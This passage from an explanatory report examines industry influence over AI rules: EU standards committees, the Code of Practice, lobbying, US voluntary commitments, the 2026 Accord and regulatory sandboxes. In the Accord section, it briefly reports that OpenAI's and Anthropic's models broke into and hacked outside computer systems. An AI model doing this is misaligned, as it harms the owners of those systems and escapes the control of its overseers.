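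| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (partial list) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Not stated |

The JTC 21 list is incomplete. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's membership. The list may also be biased towards consultants, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. Consultants advertise their expertise to win clients, so they may be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants.

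A March 2025 survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform closed to the public. The survey may conflict less with Corporate Europe Observatory's count than it seems to. If all 24 consultants on the Observatory's list had called themselves independent, the non-corporate share of that list would be 62%. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants in JTC 21 do not have to name their clients.

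National committees matter because national bodies cast the votes. A multinational with branches in several countries can join the committee in each of them. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present their committee's agreed position but could help shape it beforehand.

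Few of the people included in headcounts also do the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the AI standards and five at most wrote them.

Companies can pay for the time spent on standards work more easily than campaign groups can. Experts usually cover their own travel, national bodies charge membership fees, and one expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to documents. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, which can take part but not vote. Their average grants range from €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and have to cover standards of every kind. A Commission evaluation found that EU money offset most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggled with the length of the process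 and patchy participation at national level.

Some of these groups nevertheless have important roles. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

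A dispute over EN 18286 also shows how much influence industry could have. International standards bodies had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Microsoft employee who had edited it became JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use 42001. Companies that already followed it would have had little left to do.

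The two sides differed over the meaning of risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the standard elsewhere.

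Companies with many seats and a ready-made text did not get what they wanted on the central point, but they may have gained from the dispute anyway. It delayed work on quality management for more than a year, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof, and a company that sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have behaved the same way.

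Some influence also comes before a European committee meets. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones, so whoever wrote the international texts had already decided much of what JTC 21 would discuss. Six of seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not find out who was writing these standards or read the minutes. The European Commission replied that it did not have a list of the experts' employers, because JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also objected to applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is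 a good reason not to ban industry experts, but publishing their employers' names would not exclude anyone.

In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The finding is evidence against the suspicion that the Commission simply approves whatever industry sends, but it does not settle whether a particular standard protects the public, because it concerns only the Commission's conduct.

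### Drafting the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code of practice until harmonised standards for those models exist. The AI Office opened the drafting with an online plenary in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

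All participants could comment on drafts. Providers of general-purpose models also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. There is a practical reason for this, since a developer may not want to discuss its security or training methods in front of competitors and campaigners. But the workshops also let developers object to a clause when nobody was there to defend it.

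The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories had to assess, but the third draft made assessing it optional. The final Code requires signatories to assess the four risks described earlier. It also requires them to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, which restores some of what the third draft had removed.

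The final text dropped some costly duties but still calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. Signatories can skip it if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often if evaluators remain scarce.

In April 2025, before the final text of the Code appeared, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which is German, published *Coded for Privileged Access*. They argued that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process and had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code, as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported. The companies they named included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

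The Commission says that independent experts prepared the Code with input from industry, civil society, academics and member states. Bengio and fellow chair Nuria Oliver had defended the first draft by saying that model providers would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were uniquely placed to address. These replies answer the complaint that industry wrote the Code, but not the one about the private workshops.

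The move on discrimination is consistent with dilution because it reduced what developers had to do, but it does not show that developers caused the change. The chairs may have decided that the Act's rules on high-risk systems dealt with discrimination better. Pressure also came from the US government, which opposed the Code and called it anti-innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

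Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the Code was stricter than at least one large developer would accept, though a company can reject even a weak code if it thinks it can comply more cheaply without one.

Signatories still have a say in how the Code works through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that supports consistent implementation. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an August 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that such arrangements make large companies "co-stewards" of the rules. It compares the AI Act and the Code with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The study makes a reasonable case that officials have come to depend on these companies, but it does not link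 any clause to a company's request.

### Public comments in the United States

Public comments leave a better record of what companies ask for. The earlier finding that businesses cite less evidence than other commenters came from Tran and colleagues, who started with 13,698 comments to ten federal agencies and removed 10,452 because they were shorter than two pages.

At equal length, comments from other organisations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. The gap was widest for research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

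This is less reassuring than it looks, partly because trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. A company that leaves the legal argument to its association will seem poorly prepared even if its industry is not. The business category also includes any firm that commented on AI, so the results are not specific to frontier developers.

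Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health. Only 38 of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55% of self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities.

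None of this measures influence. Many of the agencies' requests have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments.

### What lobbying registers record

In the United States, companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. In the EU's transparency register, technology companies and their associations declared about €151 million a year by October 2025, compared with €113 million in 2023. The EU total covers all their lobbying, from competition law to data protection, so nobody can tell how much was spent on AI.

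Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 66% of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on AI that year were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–2022. For high-level Commission officials, the share was 86%. The figures date from the final negotiations over the AI Act and may not describe lobbying today.

A large share of meetings shows that companies had access, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. A company may hold many meetings because officials rejected its earlier requests.

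### Following a request into the final text

No published study appears to trace an AI company's proposal from submission to the final wording of a standard, the Code or a US rule. Researchers have compared comments with final rules on other subjects. Those who analysed large numbers of comments by computer found at best weak associations between what commenters requested and what the rules contained, according to Tran and colleagues.

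A *TIME* investigation comes closest to showing regulatory capture in AI. In June 2023 the magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted after OpenAI sent the paper lacked earlier wording that would have treated such systems as high-risk. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so OpenAI's effect is hard to isolate. Parliament's version also created separate duties for the models behind these systems. A critic would still have to show that the public was worse off with those duties than with the high-risk wording.

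The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better documented than most of JTC 21's decisions because insiders talked about it and the Commission published its reasons. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part. A researcher who compared two drafts could see that a requirement had become weaker, but not who had asked for the change or why. The Code is easier to study because all three drafts and the final text are public, although there is no public record of what the providers said in their workshops.

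## Voluntary commitments from 2023 to 2026

The US federal government has relied mostly on promises that companies can break without penalty, whereas European standards and codes can acquire legal force. The White House has produced three voluntary frameworks since 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced another at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House testing framework, August 2026 | The Accord, September 2026 |
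|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | White House officials, in talks with companies | The two governments, in talks with companies | The White House | Reportedly Meta's chief executive |
| How many companies signed? | 7, later 16 | 16 at first | Not public | 6 |
| How precise is it? | Eight broad promises | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Not public | One page; dates added in December |
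| Who checks compliance? | Nobody | Nobody | Not public | Company boards, and auditors the companies hire |
| What is the penalty for a breach? | None | None | None | None |

### The promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report what their models could and could not do. The last two promises were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

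In the July text, these promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had no models to test under them. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, whereas two people answering at random would have agreed on about 240. The whole team discussed the rest.

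| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was 53%. The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it gives Palantir a zero in one place and full marks in another.

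A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that generate no audio or images received full marks for identifying AI-generated content. The eight that do generate them still averaged 84%.

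Companies did best on the promises that suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations of their main model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes reports that help companies carry out such commitments. But membership may not explain the difference, because the forum includes most of the leading developers, which have more staff to write public documents.

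The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report after, say, six months. This would help outsiders distinguish new safety work from work a company would have done anyway.

No official body judged compliance, so companies could also decide for themselves that they had complied. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted documents it had published about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues credited only sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

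### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of severe risk that the company considered intolerable. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The first 16 signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments covered a wider range of countries than the American ones.

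Companies make a strict promise not to deploy a model that crosses a certain threshold, but they choose the threshold themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of the frameworks and found that most companies had left the threshold vague.

Some companies were also late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments, and it faced bad publicity but no penalty. The accusation was hard to prove or refute because the commitments include transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

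### Companies that loosened their own frameworks

A company can avoid breaking a voluntary commitment by changing it first. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

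Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, and added that government action on AI safety had moved slowly.

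Both companies' reasons amount to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that pauses alone bears all the losses and its rivals take its customers. The argument is plausible, but each company also gains commercially from accepting it, and it would justify loosening almost any voluntary promise that competitors have not also made. A law binding every developer would address this problem better than another promise.

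Anthropic has given up its strictest promise, but in return it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. METR critically reviewed one of them in 2026. Outsiders have more evidence than before.

Neither change is regulatory capture, because no official made or weakened a rule. But a company's framework can acquire legal effect later, as it does under California's SB 53. That law requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not forbid loosening the framework, so a company can still reduce its own legal duties.

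### The Accord

The White House's August 2026 framework is the hardest of the four to assess because officials have not published its terms. Unless they do, outsiders cannot judge how demanding it is or tell when a company ignores it.

The White House published the Accord on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched it at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact during that dinner, the week before the signing. If so, the Accord took days to prepare, while the EU's Code of Practice took about ten months.

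The head of a company covered by the pledge reportedly wrote the first draft of the whole text. This is unusually direct evidence of industry influence, though it rests partly on an unnamed source. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's Code, which suggests that it finds the Accord easier to accept. A critic who calls this capture would still have to show that the public ended up worse off. Even a weak pledge may be an improvement if the White House would otherwise have done nothing.

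Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the Accord. Both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so the Accord covers fewer companies than its predecessors did. It is also only "morally binding", a phrase Trump used, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced five, which Stan lists:

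- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, it should hire an external auditor.
- It should also have announced a timetable for technical safety controls by then.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- It should also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance by then.

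The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The wording fits the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On 1 January, anyone can ask Nvidia or Meta for the name of its auditor. But the board meeting is only an aim, and a company could meet every deadline with a small team, a narrow audit, a timetable lasting years and standards it wrote itself.

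The company also runs the controls, employs the monitoring team, appoints the board committee and hires the auditor, which gives it power over much of the checking. An internal team may find a problem and still fail to persuade its managers. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

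Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they cannot inspect one another's systems, and they may prefer to stay quiet if they expect to be exposed in return.

The government is still working out how to oversee the Accord. Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that settled the December dates. The task force can call the companies to a meeting and embarrass one that misses a deadline, but the Accord gives it no power to fine them.

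The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could also take legal action against a company that breaks a public promise. It can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. The vaguer the promise, the harder such a case would be. It would be easier to bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than against one whose auditor did a poor job.

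### In place of law, or ahead of it

Critics argue that voluntary frameworks replace law, because officials can cite the frameworks as proof that they have acted. Defenders reply that the frameworks help prepare for law by letting companies and governments learn what works. The 2023 commitments support the defenders' view, at least in their wording, since companies intended to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

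In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the voluntary commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that requirement. The voluntary commitments remained, but nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

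California provides the best evidence that voluntary practice can become law. In SB 53, the legislature noted that some developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. It then required the largest developers to publish a framework. The earlier promises helped because legislators could point to working examples, and companies could hardly claim that publishing a framework was impossible. Anthropic, which first published its own in 2023, endorsed the bill.

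The year before, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and it would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor objected that the bill targeted large models whether or not they were used in risky settings. SB 53 stayed much closer to what leading developers already did. This fits the former congressional staffer's remark to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require their existing practices.

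In California, voluntary frameworks prepared the way for a disclosure law that still largely let developers decide how much risk to take. The record does not show that the frameworks caused the stricter bill to fail. Opponents had many other arguments against it, including its possible effects on start-ups and open-source models.

The evidence that voluntary commitments are substituting for regulation is stronger in Washington. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the work as finished. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord,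 called it only "a start". The text is compatible with his view because it mentions future laws or regulations, but it does not commit anyone to propose one.

The Accord may not have displaced any law, because an administration that dislikes regulation might have declined to regulate anyway. To show that it did, a critic would need evidence that officials or members of Congress dropped or voted down a particular proposal because the companies had signed.

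## Regulatory sandboxes in the EU and in finance

Companies also choose whether to enter a regulatory sandbox, where they test products under supervision with some relief from penalties, but the authority that runs it acts under a law. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, took the idea from clinical trials of medicines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Nineteen EU member states had one by 2024, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

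The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Financial sandboxes help firms whose products fit badly into old rules, and some waive those rules during testing. AI Act sandboxes are meant to help firms comply with a new law, and they generally do not waive any rules.

### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up has built a tool that sorts job applications, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would let the start-up apply to join a sandbox if the tool is not yet on the market or is about to undergo a substantial modification. The Commission adopted the final rules on 10 November 2026, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the recitals that explain them.

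The national authority considers whether the project raises a real legal difficulty, how much regulators could learn from it, and how mature, novel and useful to the public it is. The authority has three months to decide, according to the text of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*. Small firms have priority and pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs. The authority may charge larger firms what their participation costs. In Spain's first round, the authorities accepted 12 of 44 applicants, and innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the score.

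The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It sets out the aims, the legal requirements they will examine, an end date and, if the risks require them, safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. The plan for the hiring tool might cover accuracy and bias against older applicants but leave out cybersecurity, which the start-up would then have to handle on its own.

During the test, officials advise the start-up on how the law applies to its tool. The start-up can run simulations or, if the plan allows, try the tool on real applicants. Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health or energy. A commercial hiring tool would be unlikely to qualify. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights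 that cannot be adequately reduced, and it must then inform the AI Office.

At the end, the authority gives the start-up an exit report on the activities, results and lessons and, on request, written proof of what it did. Neither document approves the tool for sale or creates the presumption of legal compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard. But the authorities that enforce the Act's product rules and the bodies that certify products must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

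The provider of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. The exit report would therefore matter mainly as evidence in the start-up's own file, and later if an enforcement authority asked questions. The sandbox could also be the only time a public official examines the tool before employers start using it.

### Protection from fines

Authorities may not fine a participant under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and terms of participation and follows their guidance in good faith. Article 57, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends this protection to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. For example, if the data protection authority had advised the start-up on the hiring tool, it could not fine the start-up for breaching data protection law in the sandbox.

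The protection covers only fines. An authority can still find that the start-up broke the law and order it to make changes, and rejected applicants can sue for any damage the test caused them. Ahern thinks this liability could discourage firms from taking part and suggests requiring insurance.

Article 57 sets no explicit end date for the protection from fines. Its conditions refer to the sandbox plan and to participation, so the natural reading is that a firm can again be fined for what it does after it leaves the sandbox. If its product later proved discriminatory, the firm could still argue that it had done exactly what officials advised.

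### The Digital Omnibus and the sandboxes so far

The Digital Omnibus gave member states an extra year to set up their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. It also widened access to sandboxes and real-world testing from August 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* records. The Commission's rules must now cover how data protection authorities supervise sandboxes.

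The AI Office may now run its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. The law firm CMS gave 2028 as the starting date when the Omnibus was still a proposal. The sandbox could bring frontier developers into a scheme designed mainly for small firms, because the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small and medium-sized companies will have priority, but if the AI Office admitted a product from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be advising a company that it was also investigating.

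Spain started testing AI systems in its sandbox in April 2025. The first participants included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system and a system for checking job applications. In June 2025, Ahern found no other member state with an AI Act sandbox in operation. Five had plans under way, four had announced intentions, and 16 had published no detailed plans. She did not classify Greece. In July 2026, a Greek parliamentary committee began debating a bill that includes a sandbox (Amprazis, 2026, *AI Act στην Ελλάδα*). The Spanish pilot is still the best documented, and it is unclear how many other member states have admitted companies to sandboxes since Ahern's count.

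Governments also want more sandboxes outside AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that member states agreed in December 2026 on common principles for sandboxes in any field, which can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If exemptions become normal in other fields, companies will probably ask for them in AI too.

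### How supervision could soften

Sandboxes are voluntary, and companies that don't like the terms can instead follow a harmonised standard once one exists, hire lawyers, or pay for private testing that does not expose them to a regulator. Ahern expects people to judge member states by how agile and competitive their sandboxes are. A sandbox with few participants may therefore look like a failure even if the authority was right to turn applicants away. An official who suspends a test may also discourage other companies from applying.

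The authority also has little to offer. It cannot waive the AI Act or certify a product, so the most valuable thing it controls is its interpretation of the law. The authority loses nothing by interpreting the law generously, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. The Act also encourages generous interpretation, because Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Legislators chose that objective openly, so a decision that favours a participant is not in itself a sign of regulatory capture.

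Advice can also make later enforcement awkward. Suppose officials tell the start-up that its tool may reject qualified older applicants more often than younger ones, as long as the gap stays below five percentage points. Two years later, a trade union shows that thousands of people missed out on interviews because of a four-point gap. To act against the start-up, the authority would have to admit that its advice was wrong. Even an official with no sympathy for the company might prefer to leave the case alone.

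The authority is meant to learn from the companies it supervises, which gives participants a chance to shape its views. Under the draft rules, an exit report should include good practices, tools and benchmarks that others could copy. If the start-up brings a convenient way to measure bias, and the authority has too few specialists to suggest a better one, the authority may recommend that method to everybody, even if the start-up has misled no one. Ahern cites research suggesting that firms could use such early contact to win market share while regulators are still working out their response to AI.

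Finally, sandboxes may compete with one another. The European Parliamentary Research Service, which describes the schemes' benefits and risks in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), warns in a briefing that uneven resources could lead providers to deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. Ahern adds that a sandbox might attract companies because it has a reputation for regulatory capture. Participation has the same legal effect across the EU, so one country's lenient advice could help a company sell its product in the other 26. Luxembourg's sandbox will reportedly offer an "assurance of compliance" but leave certification to others. Ahern considers this pragmatic, but it comes close to the approval that the Act withholds.

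All of this is prediction, because Ahern studied the law and governments' published plans, mostly before there were any sandboxes to observe. She has no record of what officials told a participant. Her concerns also partly offset each other, since if a sandbox offers so little that companies stay away, few of them will search Europe for a lenient one.

### Funding and survival in the British sandbox

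The strongest statistical evidence comes from finance. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to firms that entered the FCA's sandbox. Because the FCA admits firms in cohorts, the study could compare firms in earlier cohorts with firms in later cohorts that had not yet entered. It also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

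After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive, and they filed more patents. Cornelli and colleagues found signs that the sandbox reduced the cost of dealing with regulation and investors' uncertainty about the firms.

Comparing cohorts addresses the objection that the FCA picks promising firms that would have attracted investors anyway, because the FCA picked the later entrants too. The comparison cannot fully rule out that firms apply just when they are ready to raise money. Matching has a similar weakness, because two firms can look alike in the data even if only one has a good product.

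Investors may also read too much into admission to the sandbox. If they put money into a firm because they think the FCA has checked it thoroughly, funding will rise whether or not the check was thorough. A lenient sandbox could therefore produce the same 15% rise as a strict one. The study's results suggest that a sandbox helps firms, but they are not evidence of how well the FCA supervised them.

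Evidence of how sandboxes affect the wider market is less clear. Ahern cites research that found more investment in financial technology after sandboxes opened, but also a World Bank survey in which policymakers gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition. A sandbox directly helps only the firms it admits, and the FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications for its first two cohorts.

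### Enforcement and harm after exit

No published study appears to compare firms that left a sandbox with similar firms that never entered one, either on enforcement actions or on harm to consumers. Ahern notes a general shortage of research on whether sandboxes work.

One reason may be that such a study would need many firms. If regulators normally took action against 3% of financial start-ups within five years, about three out of 100 sandbox firms would face action. Six cases would be double the normal rate, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in 12. Spain's 12 participants are too few to detect a difference of that size.

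Enforcement figures would also be hard to interpret. If sandbox firms faced fewer penalties than others, the reason might be that they had learned to obey the law, or that officials were reluctant to punish firms they had advised. Researchers would need evidence that the sandbox authority does not control, such as court judgments, complaints to an ombudsman or findings by another regulator. Applicants who narrowly missed admission would make the best comparison group.

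Companies can misuse their admission to a regulatory sandbox to suggest that the regulator endorses them, which critics call "risk-washing". In 2020 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used its sandbox to give Payactiv, which offers workers early access to their wages, protection from liability under some lending rules. The bureau later objected to public statements that wrongly suggested it endorsed the company. Payactiv then asked to leave the sandbox so that it could change its fees, and the bureau ended the arrangement in 2022. The bureau's objection is evidence against the idea that a regulator will always protect a company it has admitted.

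### What regulators and small firms gain

A sandbox reduces information asymmetry by giving officials a rare chance to watch a company build and test a system. The draft rules let officials ask for additional information when they need it for supervision, and require them to keep secure records. An authority that had examined three hiring tools this way would be harder to mislead about a fourth.

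Sandboxes give small firms access to officials that large firms already have. A start-up with ten employees cannot staff several standards committees, as Microsoft does, or meet privately with the people who drafted the Code of Practice, as the developers of general-purpose models did. If regulators heard only from large companies, they would get their idea of what is practical from those companies, so a sandbox that favours small firms can dilute that influence.

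Other firms benefit when the authority publishes what it has learned. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, issued guidelines in December 2025 that drew on its pilot. Publication also lets critics see and challenge advice that was given privately.

However, World Bank research, as Ahern reports it, found that sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few firms, while advice centres can help many more, and sooner. Advice centres also create weaker relationships between officials and particular companies. But officials who only answer questions learn less about how AI systems behave.

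### Safeguards

The Act already contains several safeguards against lenient supervision, although most of them depend on the authority or the participant.

| Safeguard | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| The authority can suspend a dangerous test and must inform the AI Office | The same authority needs companies to volunteer |
| Participants remain liable for damage to others | An injured person has to discover the damage and prove its cause |
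| Data protection authorities supervise the use of personal data, and other authorities join where relevant | They may lack staff who understand AI |
| Authorities publish annual reports on their sandboxes | Each authority reports on its own work |
| The Commission and the member states' AI Board evaluate the sandboxes | An independent evaluation is optional |
| All authorities use common templates and selection criteria | Officials can still interpret the law differently |

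The Commission strengthened the rule on templates between the draft and the final version, while companies were pressing for simplicity elsewhere. The draft required authorities only to take the templates into account, but the recitals Europalov reproduces expect authorities to apply them, with changes only where strictly necessary. The stronger rule makes it harder for a country to attract companies with an easier procedure.

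Follow-up after participants leave a sandbox remains weak. The European Commission's draft allowed voluntary follow-up to assess whether participation had been effective, promote the use of AI and prepare the annual report. It did not mention checking whether a product had harmed anyone. Enforcement authorities could ask the sandbox authority for further information, but only after they had started examining the product.

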